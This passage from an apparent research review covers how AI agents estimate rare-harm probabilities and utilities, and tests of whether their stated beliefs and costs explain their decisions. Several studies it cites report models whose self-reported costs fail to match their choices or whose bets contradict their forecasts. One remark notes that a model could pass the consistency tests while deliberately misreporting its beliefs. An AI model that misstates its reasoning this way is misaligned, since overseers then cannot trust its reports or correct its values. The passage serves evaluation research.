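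Calibration error can also be smaller than the error of individual estimates, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin partly offset each other. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared AI agents' published success rates on cybersecurity tasks with estimates from panels of five simulated experts, who saw the results of other agents. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the calibration error was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark, while the average error of a single estimate was 4.5 to 6.1 points.

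These are good estimates. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points, and two panels of human experts in a related study differed by 16.6 points. An error of 5 points would rarely matter for a choice with a threshold of 40%, but it is about 50 times a threshold of 0.1%. Absolute errors usually shrink as the true rate approaches zero, so the result doesn't show how well the same models would estimate a very small risk.

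Checking a very small probability also takes a lot of data. An agent would need to make about 3,000 harmless deletions in a row before we could be 95% confident that the risk of harm per deletion was below 0.1%. Most collections of forecasting questions contain far fewer comparable cases.

### Calibration for a particular decision

One remedy is to test probabilities only where they affect a choice. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call this decision calibration. It concerns a user who has a loss function $\ell$, which gives the cost of each action for each outcome, and a rule $\delta$ for choosing an action from the predicted probabilities $\hat{p}$. The prediction is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions and rules if every combination satisfies

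$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{Y},\delta(\hat{p}))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat{p}))\big]$$

The left side is the loss the user expects, because $\hat{Y}$ is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities. The right side is the loss the user suffers on average, because $Y$ is the real outcome.

This guarantees that any user whose loss function is in the set can't do better by following a decision rule designed for one of the other loss functions, and knows in advance how large the average loss will be.

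For a single go-or-stop choice, an auditor can simply divide past cases into those where the agent went ahead and those where it stopped, then compare the average stated probability of harm with the actual frequency of harm in each group. In the example with 10,000 deletions, the stated probabilities imply 5 harmful ones, but the auditor would find about 15. The comparison reveals the problem even though the calibration error looks tiny.

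Zhao and colleagues also proved which decisions the usual kinds of calibration cover. Confidence calibration, which concerns only the model's top answer, is sufficient for a user choosing between giving that answer and declining. Perfect confidence calibration would therefore have prevented the loss of 20 per answer. But it guarantees nothing for a doctor choosing among several treatments. Calibration of the full set of probabilities protects every user, but checking it can take an impractical amount of data. As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues cover every loss function that has a limited number of actions, which takes far less data.

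Zhao and colleagues tried this on a neural network that classified skin lesions into seven types with about 90% accuracy. In their example, a hospital decides whether to treat a patient, and failing to treat a malignant lesion leads to a much larger loss than treating a harmless one. The hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the network's probabilities implied. The researchers then repeatedly looked for the division of cases with the largest gap between predictions and outcomes, and adjusted the predictions to close that gap. Afterwards, expected and actual losses almost matched.

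Across 500 randomly generated loss functions, however, decisions improved only slightly. The correction mainly gave the hospital accurate estimates of its losses, which helps it prepare for them but not decide which patients to treat differently. A forecaster who predicts the overall rate for every case is also decision calibrated, but can't tell a dangerous deletion from a safe one.

High stakes also weaken the guarantee, because in practice a predictor can only be approximately decision calibrated, and the error Zhao and colleagues allow grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. With L at 1,000, a tolerance of 0.001 permits a gap of about 1 between expected and actual loss, which is as large as the gain from a successful deletion.

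### Where the levels of a scale should lie

Even a very coarse scale can lead to the right choices. Zhao and colleagues show that for one fixed decision, a user can merge a decision-calibrated predictor's values into no more levels than there are actions, without changing any choice. A go-or-stop decision needs only two levels, as long as the boundary between them is at the decision threshold.

When the threshold is 50%, the ordinary words "likely" and "unlikely" already make the distinction an agent needs. Even a phrase that straddles the threshold does little harm. If "about even" covers 45% to 55%, and G and L are both 1, an agent that relies on the phrase loses at most 0.1 in expected utility. A phrase that covers 0 to 10% is equally wide, but in the deletion example an agent that goes ahead could lose up to 99.

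The reader still has to place the word on the correct side of the threshold. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they called this "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

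When a probability is a starting point that will be combined with later evidence, rounding it increases the expected loss even far from the threshold. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) analyses this case and gives the example of a referee who decides whether a player has committed a foul from an imperfect view of the play and the player's record. The referee can't remember every player's exact rate of fouls, so he sorts the players into a few groups and uses one rate for each. Any error in the rate changes how clearly he must see a foul before he calls it. On a fine scale, the loss from rounding grows roughly with the square of the rounding error, so doubling the number of levels cuts that loss to about a quarter.

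The best position for the levels depends on how bad each error is compared with the other. In Varshney and Varshney's example, an evenly spaced scale did nearly as well as the best possible one when both errors were equally bad. When one error was four times as bad as the other, the best levels shifted towards one end and the gap in performance between the two scales grew. By the same reasoning, a verbal scale for the deletion problem should have several phrases for risks below 1%, where everyday English has almost none.

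Data from human forecasters fit this theory. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about world events between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a range that a phrase might cover, and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. The increase in the average error was as follows:

| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
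|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases, official US ranges of 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven phrases, equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels of confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two levels | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The two seven-phrase scales differ mainly in where their boundaries lie. The official scale has narrow ranges at the ends, with "remote" covering risks up to 5%, and this avoided most of the loss for superforecasters, who were the top 2% of performers each year.

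Rounding to seven equal ranges raised the superforecasters' error by 85.8% for forecasts in the lowest and highest ranges, but by only 1.8% for forecasts near 50%. The percentage at the extremes is large partly because the original errors there were so small. If an event has a 1% chance, changing the forecast from 1% to 7% raises the expected error from 0.0099 to 0.0135, an increase of 36% but only 0.0036 in absolute terms.

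Among all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly reduced the median error. Under a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it reduced the average error too. Forecasters who say 1% too readily score better when it is rounded to 7%. Coarse phrases might protect an overconfident model in the same way, so finer numbers are useful only if the model can distinguish between events with different probabilities.

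A Brier score can't show how much expected utility an agent would lose by rounding its belief in a particular decision. Suppose the loss L is 19 times the gain G, so the agent should act only if the probability of the loss is below 5%. Changing a correct 1% to 7% then makes the agent stop and forgo an expected gain of 0.8G. If L is 1,000G, the agent should stop at either probability, so the same change makes no difference.

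### Tests on rare events

Few studies directly test whether language models state very small probabilities accurately. Most recent work on rare events and language models estimates how often a model itself does something rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, uses 500 samples to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt, down to about 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. These methods could help a developer decide whether to release a model, but they don't test whether the model can accurately estimate the risk of deleting a file.

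The closest evidence concerns less extreme events. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had about 30 models forecast quantities such as a country's treasury in a strategy game or the number of cases in an epidemic. Each model gave values ranging from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its forecast. In the game, more capable models forecast better at short range but worse at the longest range.

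To find out why, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend. More capable models again did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth was linear before the drop, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. In the exponential case, the more capable models identified the growth pattern but extended it too far, which raised their 90% values. Their 10% values hardly changed, so they were no worse at allowing for a collapse.

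The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, measles, US house prices and hyperinflation. Telling the models what the numbers described reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

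Yes-or-no forecasting questions, a common type of test, would not have revealed this failure. In the strategy game, more capable models scored better on such questions, for example whether a treasury would exceed its earlier level. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question can't be worse than 1, however absurd the forecast behind the answer, so a good record on these questions is weak evidence that a model's extreme values are sound.

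Merrill and colleagues tested nothing more extreme than a 10% chance and set most of the models to reason as little as possible, so their results don't show that strong models underestimate rare disasters. However, the models that did reason showed a stronger version of the effect. Overestimating an epidemic can also be the less harmful mistake, because a hospital that prepares for too many patients wastes some money, while one that prepares for too few may be unable to treat them.

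Better probabilities for extreme events may require training aimed at those events. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) found that leading statistical models of UK wind speeds were poorly calibrated for extreme winds. Changing the training objective improved those forecasts but made forecasts of ordinary winds less well calibrated. If language models face the same trade-off, a developer might accept it for an agent that deletes files, because nearly all the possible loss comes from rare cases, but not for a general assistant.

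## Utilities built from rankings, self-reports and observed choices

Even an agent that knew the exact probability of harm would need to know how bad the harm would be. If it estimated the loss in the file-deletion example at 10G when it was 1,000G, it would set the threshold at 9.1% instead of 0.1% and delete the files at a 5% risk. Researchers can get utilities from a language model by having it rank outcomes, by asking what losses it assigns to them, or by inferring those losses from its decisions. A ranking leaves out the size of the differences, and the losses models report often don't match what they do. Inferred losses usually match better, but inferring them requires knowing what the model believed when it decided.

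### What a Bradley–Terry score measures

In the Bradley–Terry model, which DeLLMa uses to turn rankings into utilities, the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

A lead of 3 means that the judge prefers $i$ 95% of the time, and a lead of 5 means 99.3%. Adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Zermelo was interested in tournaments, where this kind of score works well because a strong player is one who usually wins.

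A utility has to measure how much better one outcome is than another, which is different from how often people prefer it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a chatbot's answers, one that corrects an obvious spelling mistake and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

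The scores do measure utility if the judge perceives each item's true utility plus a random error whose typical size is the same for every item. If the errors also follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly, and the scores are the true utilities in units of that error. Even then, comparisons can't measure large differences. The judge would choose the worse item about once in 22,000 comparisons when the better item leads by 10, and about once in 500 million when it leads by 20, so a thousand comparisons without a reversal couldn't distinguish the two leads.

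The same limitation applies to general surveys of what models prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The largest models were very consistent, with less than a 1% chance of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a statistical model closely related to Bradley–Terry to the choices. They note that plain preferences of this kind determine only how a utility function ranks outcomes, so the consistency alone doesn't show how much more a model values one outcome than another.

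### When evenly spaced scores fail

Suppose a decision can lead to outcomes worth +10, −10 and −10,000, and a language model ranks them correctly. The ranking implies three consistent pairwise comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model has no finite solution for such data, because raising the score of an item that always wins keeps improving the fit. The general condition for a finite solution, which Ford published in 1957, is that however the items are split into two groups, each group contains an item that beats one in the other.

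Programmers usually solve this by adding a penalty for large scores. The usual penalties treat positive and negative scores alike, so reversing the ranking and flipping the sign of every score leaves the fitting problem unchanged. The three scores therefore come out evenly spaced. With a suitable unit, they are 1, 0 and −1, and they would be the same even if the worst outcome were worth −11.

Now suppose the agent can accept a sure −10 or take a gamble with a 95% chance of the best outcome and a 5% chance of the worst. The gamble's average score is

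$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90$$

which beats the score of 0 for the sure loss. Its true average is

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-10{,}000) = -490.5$$

so the agent gives up 480.5 in expected utility by taking it. With these scores, the agent would accept any chance of the worst outcome below 50%, whereas the correct threshold is about 0.2%.

Multiplying the scores by a constant or shifting them all doesn't help, because the middle score stays halfway between the others. Adding outcomes worth −100 and −1,000 to the ranking would put the worst outcome further behind, but only because the programmer happened to list more bad outcomes. In a single consistent ranking of 32 outcomes, the same symmetry makes the gap between the two worst equal to the gap between the two best.

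Evenly spaced scores are harmless when the real differences between outcomes are similar. For outcomes worth +10, 0 and −10, the scores 1, 0 and −1 are exactly right. A farmer choosing between crops with similar revenues may therefore lose little by relying on a ranking.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method for training language models on people's preferences can always find the model the developer would most prefer if it sees only which of two answers is better. In their example, model A corrects a medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B gives slightly better answers to two other questions, each improvement worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far more valuable.

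### Recovering the sizes

Gambles can supply the missing scale. Suppose the agent must choose between a sure −10 and a gamble that gives −10,000 with probability $q$ and +10 otherwise. It should be indifferent when

$$(1-q) \times 10 - q \times 10{,}000 = -10$$

which gives $q = 20/10{,}010$, or about 0.2%. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the middle one has utility $1-q$, or 0.998. The gamble with a 95% chance of the best outcome then scores only 0.95, so the agent correctly takes the sure loss.

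However, the answer has to be precise. If the agent rounded $q$ to 1%, its answer would imply that the worst outcome is worth −1,990, about a fifth of the true loss, and rounding to 0 would imply an infinite loss. Small probabilities therefore cause the same difficulty when a programmer uses them to measure utilities.

A series of choices can estimate $q$ without asking the model for a number. The first choice could set $q$ at 50%, the next at 25%, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten consistent choices would narrow $q$ to a range of about 0.1 percentage points. But the model would have to respond differently to a 0.1% and a 0.3% chance of disaster, and few studies have tested whether models do.

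Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. This took only about 6% to 10% longer than asking which answer was better. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which answer people preferred. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because only the first model had learned from amounts of money. The payments were hypothetical, and the fixed budget they came from makes it hard to express that one error is thousands of times worse than another.

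### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even utilities on the right scale contain errors, and choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one that has been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three options that are all worth 0. Each estimate is correct on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

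The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the average disappointment is 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. The disappointment grows with the number of options. If 30 options are equally good, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high.

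If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice among them. But comparing that estimate with a known alternative, such as stopping, can lead the agent to choose wrongly. Suppose an agent can either stop or delete one of five folders, each with a 0.5% chance of causing harm, and L is 1,000G. Deleting any of them has an expected utility of about −4G, so the agent should stop. If a scaffold estimates each risk from 64 random draws, a given folder appears completely safe 73% of the time. With separate draws for each folder, at least one of the five appears completely safe 99.8% of the time, and the agent deletes it.

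Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards a typical value. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m)$$

where $x$ is the original estimate, $m$ is the average value of such options, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of their true values, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose $m$ is 0 and $\tau$ is 5. Plan A has an estimate of 10 with an error of 5, and plan B has an estimate of 8 with an error of 1. The corrected values are 5.0 for A and 7.7 for B, so the correction reverses the choice.

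The same principle applies to a rare disaster, although the normal formula doesn't suit it. The agent with five folders should start from the usual risk of deleting such a folder, and 64 harmless draws should lower that estimate only modestly. To apply the correction, a programmer has to know how large the errors are. Asking a model the same question several times reveals its random errors, but not an error that it makes every time.

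### Inferring costs from diagnoses

Revealed preferences are the values or costs that best explain an agent's choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated them in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the same models and four medical problems as in their test of conditional forecasts. In one prompt, they asked the model for the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, they described the same patient and asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. The model could therefore diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

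If $p$ is the stated probability, the expected costs of the three actions are

$$C(\text{diagnose}) = (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad C(\text{rule out}) = p\,c_{FN}, \qquad C(\text{defer}) = c_D$$

where $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ are again the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and $c_D$ is the cost of deferring. Real decisions rarely follow such a rule perfectly, so Yamin and colleagues assume that the model chooses action $a$ with probability

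$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-C(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-C(a')}}$$

A program then finds the three costs that make the observed decisions most probable. Only the ratios between the costs matter for interpretation, because multiplying all three by ten doesn't change which action has the lowest cost and only makes the model choose it more reliably.

If the fitted losses are in the ratio 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring, the lowest expected loss comes from ruling out the disease when $p$ is below 12.5%, diagnosing it when $p$ is above 50%, and deferring in between. For two actions, the choice formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. But here we can recover the relative sizes of the losses, because every patient is in effect a gamble with a stated probability, and we can work out the ratios from the probabilities at which the model changes its decision.

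Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what its costs were, both for the task in general and for particular patients. They then checked how often each set of costs, combined with the stated probabilities, implied the decision the model had made:

| Model | Costs reported for the task | Costs reported for each patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
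| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched its decisions less often than picking one of the three actions at random, which would match a third of them. All the models tended to report a higher ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs than the ratio that fitted their decisions. A user who read such a report would expect the model to diagnose patients at lower probabilities than it does.

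The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because they are estimated from the same decisions they have to match. Some of the high scores may also reveal little about how a model weighs errors. For diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of GPT-5's decisions with minimal reasoning, while its self-reported costs matched none. This would happen if the model made almost the same choice for every patient. Yamin and colleagues report that some models nearly always deferred on some tasks, which produces a fitted deferral cost close to zero. Such decisions contain almost no information about how the model weighs false negatives against false positives.

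On three of the four medical problems, the costs Llama reported for each patient matched its decisions more often than the fitted costs did, the reverse of its average result. For heart disease, the reported costs matched 68.0% of decisions and the fitted costs matched 49.5%. This is possible because the program maximises the probability of the decisions, not the number of matches. So the evidence against self-reports is strong for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, but much weaker for Llama.

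### Telling a model which costs to use

If the penalties a model assigns are wrong for the task, a user can state the right ones in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tried several sets of penalties and fitted the model's decisions again for each set. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of the settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1 moved the wrong way most often, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot.

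GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land close to the target, but the researchers defined "close" generously. They measured movement on a logarithmic scale and accepted anything from 80% to 120% of the required distance. If a model starts at a ratio of 1:1 and the target is 10:1, any result between 6.3:1 and 15.8:1 counts. For a target of 1,000:1, the accepted range is about 250:1 to 4,000:1. Those ratios correspond to decision thresholds of 0.4% and 0.025%, so a model could pass this test and still make many wrong high-stakes choices.

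When a user gave the models a better probability, their fitted utilities changed substantially, though these should have stayed the same if only the models' beliefs had changed. The models deferred less, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. The same thing happened when the prompt repeated the model's own earlier estimate, so the cause can't be that the new number was more accurate.

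Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each kind of prompt would reduce the cost of errors if it changed only what it was meant to change. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56 for instructions about costs, but −0.26 for supplied probabilities, so the second prediction failed. When they allowed supplied probabilities to change the costs too, the correlation rose to 0.75. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because they estimated the new costs from the same decisions they were predicting.

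Supplying a probability made the decisions much more consistent. When the prompt repeated the model's own estimate, the fitted costs matched 100% of GPT-5's decisions with high reasoning, up from 74.6%. When the prompt gave the true probability, they matched 99.2% of GPT-5's decisions and 98.8% of DeepSeek R1's. A scaffold can get consistent decisions from these models by putting the probability in the prompt, but its programmer should estimate the costs with that prompt, because costs estimated from ordinary conversations may not apply.

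### Whether choices can separate beliefs from utilities

The fitted costs depend on the assumption that the model decides using the probability it states. Without that assumption, different combinations of beliefs and costs can explain the same decisions. If deferring is not an option, a model should diagnose a disease when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} > 1$$

Doubling the odds of disease for every patient and halving the weight given to a missed case relative to a false alarm leaves every decision unchanged. An observer who sees only the decisions therefore can't tell whether they reflect a high estimated probability of disease or a heavy weight on missing it.

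Helzner studied how far this problem extends when an agent has more than two actions and sometimes makes mistakes. In his model, the agent chooses action $r$ with probability

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{\alpha V(r)}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha V(j)}}$$

where $V(r)$ is the expected utility of the action by the agent's own beliefs and values, on a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has 1. The number $\alpha$ measures the agent's sensitivity to expected utility. At $\alpha = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. With $\alpha = 20$, for example, an agent prefers an action that is better by 0.1 to the alternative 88% of the time.

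Helzner simulated agents with known beliefs and utilities and tried to recover both from the agents' choices. The method recovered $\alpha$ fairly well, with 90% intervals that contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations. The estimates of beliefs and utilities remained very uncertain. Beliefs and utilities affect choices only through the expected utilities they jointly produce, so an error in one can largely offset an error in the other.

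Gambles with known odds should help estimate the agent's utilities, because the agent's beliefs play no part in them. Helzner proved that a sufficiently varied set of such gambles determines the utilities, given unlimited data. But in practice, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with choices between these gambles narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8% and did not measurably reduce the error.

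Asking about gambles may still be useful. Helzner did not design the gambles to be informative, and suggests comparing a guaranteed middle outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst. A series of such questions, each chosen based on the previous answer, could narrow down a utility much faster than a fixed set of gambles. But a researcher can't assume that a few dozen gambles will be enough just because they would work in theory.

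Helzner also applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, with about 300 choices per setting. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate and which of several urns to bet on. GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity in the urn task fell from about 110 to 52 as the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, rose from 0 to 1.5. Claude showed no clear trend. But the insurance test could only have detected a trend in Claude considerably steeper than GPT-4o's, so it doesn't show that the two models differ.

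With the feature descriptions used in that experiment, no amount of data could have identified the models' beliefs, because the belief part of the model had at least 64 adjustable numbers and the choices could constrain at most 29. The method also couldn't distinguish a dislike of unknown odds from pessimistic beliefs or randomness. A developer who wanted to make an overcautious agent bolder would need to know which of these caused its caution.

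Yamin and colleagues avoid most of this uncertainty by asking for the probabilities separately and treating the answers as the model's beliefs. This makes the estimated costs precise, but any systematic error in the answers biases them. Suppose a model starts diagnosing a disease when it believes the probability is 20%, but states 10% for the same patients. Its true cost ratio is 4:1, but the fitted ratio would be 9:1.

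The researchers tested how sensitive their results were to errors in the beliefs. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5%, and averaging five answers per patient changed it by less than 2%. These checks suggest that random errors have little effect, but they would not detect a model that always states half the probability it acts on. Other tests on the same medical data are more relevant to this assumption because they check whether stated beliefs explain the models' choices.

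A mismatch between stated and actual beliefs could also explain why supplying a probability seemed to change the models' costs. The models may become less willing to defer when they see a number. Alternatively, they may have been acting on some other belief, or on no definite probability, before they were given one, and the difference may have shown up in the fitted costs. The decisions alone can't show which explanation is right. The distinction hardly matters for predicting what a model will do with the same kind of prompt, but a developer who wants to correct the model needs to know whether to change its beliefs or its values.

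A cost ratio is also hard to estimate when one error is far worse than the other, because only cases near the decision threshold reveal it. Suppose every patient in a dataset has at least a 2% risk of a disease, and a model that can't defer diagnoses it every time. Its decisions imply that it treats a false negative as at least 49 times as bad as a false positive, but the ratio could be 50 or 50,000. To find out, researchers would need to see its decisions for patients whose risk is well below 1%.

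## Whether a stated belief explains the choice

A model may state one probability and act on another, and the error weights inferred from its decisions will then be wrong. Models from 2024 and 2025 often bet against their own forecasts. In tests with decision thresholds from 5% to 33%, a single stated probability predicts most decisions by the strongest models of 2026. The tests don't cover the much lower thresholds that apply when one error is a thousand times worse than the other.

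### Bets against a model's own forecast

A simple check is to offer the model a bet. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model $100 and the market's odds, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

If the market gives an event a 20% chance, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs $0.20. A model that believes the chance is 60% should value the contract at $0.60, so it should bet on the event. It should stake the whole $100 to maximise its expected money, or $50 to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which penalises large losses more heavily.

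The researchers first checked that the models could bet correctly on a fair coin that the market priced at 25% or 75%. All seven models except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models also staked exactly the right amount.

The models did much worse on the real questions. In every version of the test, each model bet on the side its stated belief implied at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their beliefs more than half the time. Each model mostly chose the same sides under both goals, so the bets weren't random.

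The market's odds are evidence, and a model might reasonably revise its forecast when shown them. If its forecast moved from 60% to 25% in response to a market probability of 20%, its best bet under the logarithmic goal would fall from $50 to about $6. But it would still bet on the event, so a partial move towards the market can't explain bets against the event.

Some of the errors may be mistakes about betting. A model that believes an event has a 70% chance should bet against it when the market price implies 80%, because by the model's estimate that price is too high. A model that backed the likelier outcome would bet on the event instead. The coin test would not reveal this mistake, since neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

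In another experiment, Pal and colleagues gave the models trivia questions and a search tool that always returned the right answer, to use only when unsure. They assumed only that a model should search more often when it was less confident, without specifying a confidence level at which it should search. Most models did search more when less confident, but the relationship was moderate, and Mistral Small's stated confidence had effectively no relationship with how often it searched.

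The researchers also told models that their answers were wrong, to see whether they would give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly the most consistent on this test, although they had done badly at betting. Better calibration on a task only weakly predicted consistency, with an average rank correlation of 0.17, though this estimate is rough because it comes from seven models.

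### Two tests that assume no utilities

In most medical decisions, nobody tells the model what each outcome is worth, so an observer can't say which choice a given probability should lead to. Yamin and colleagues worked out two conditions that a model's choices should meet whatever its utilities are.

The sufficiency test checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition that affects its choice. Take 100 patients to whom a model gives a 30% risk, and suppose it diagnoses 50 of them and rules out the disease in the other 50. If the stated 30% is a full summary, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 45% of the diagnosed patients have it and only 15% of the others do, the choices reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. Formally, the test requires

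$$P(\theta \mid p, a) = P(\theta \mid p)$$

where $\theta$ is whether the patient has the disease, $p$ is the stated probability and $a$ is the action.

A patient's details affect the agent's expected utilities only through its belief about whether the patient is ill. Two patients to whom it assigns the same probability of disease therefore present it with the same gamble. If the agent treats them differently, the difference must come from chance, which carries no information about who is ill.

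Yamin and colleagues allow for agents that choose imperfectly. In their framework, an agent takes each action $a$ with some probability $q_a$, and it picks these probabilities to solve

$$\max_{q}\Big\{\sum_a q_a\,EU(a) - C(q)\Big\}$$

where $C$ is a penalty that depends on how the agent spreads its choices. One choice of $C$ produces the formula that Yamin and colleagues used elsewhere to fit models' costs, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Another describes an agent that is reluctant to depart from a default policy. The sufficiency condition holds for all of these agents. It also holds for people who distort probabilities and dislike losses more than they like gains, as in prospect theory.

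The framework rules out utilities that depend on the patient's details. Without this restriction, any behaviour would pass the test, because an observer could always say that the agent valued whatever it did. But the restriction means that a model could fail even if it acted on the probabilities it stated. This would happen if the model gave more weight to missing a disease in children than in adults, and its probabilities for children were also too low.

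The monotonicity test checks whether a higher stated risk moves choices towards actions suited to that risk. With only two actions, the model should diagnose the disease at least as often at 60% as at 30%. With a third action, such as deferring, the condition can't apply to each action separately, because deferring may be most common in the middle. Yamin and colleagues therefore score each action by how much better it is when the disease is present than when it is absent:

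$$d_a = U(a,\text{ill}) - U(a,\text{healthy})$$

The average score of the model's choices must not fall as the stated risk rises:

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a \quad \text{whenever } p < p'$$

For example, suppose ruling out the disease scores 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing 1:

| Stated risk | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
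| 30% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |

The model defers more at 30% than at 10% or 60%, but the average score rises throughout, so these choices pass.

The researchers sort the stated probabilities into five groups of equal size, and a program searches for scores that make the average score rise from each group to the next. The choices fail the test only if no such scores exist. The program can choose the scores freely because the test assumes nothing about utilities. A model that diagnosed fewer patients as the stated risk rose would also pass, because the program could give "diagnose" the lowest score, as if the model preferred to treat healthy people.

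Yamin and colleagues proved that choices meet both conditions exactly when some agent of this general kind could hold the stated belief and behave the same way. This doesn't show that the model holds the belief. A sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs, and a model that passes on one set of patients may fail on another. Passing the sufficiency test alone shows even less. A model that states random numbers and acts at random would pass, because its actions contain no information about the patients.

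### What the diagnoses revealed

The tests covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants, with 200 cases for each problem and five repetitions. The models were GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so a model couldn't adjust one to match the other.

Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and problem. To see how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the disease from the stated probability, and another to predict it from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by the following amounts:

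| Problem | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Colic | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
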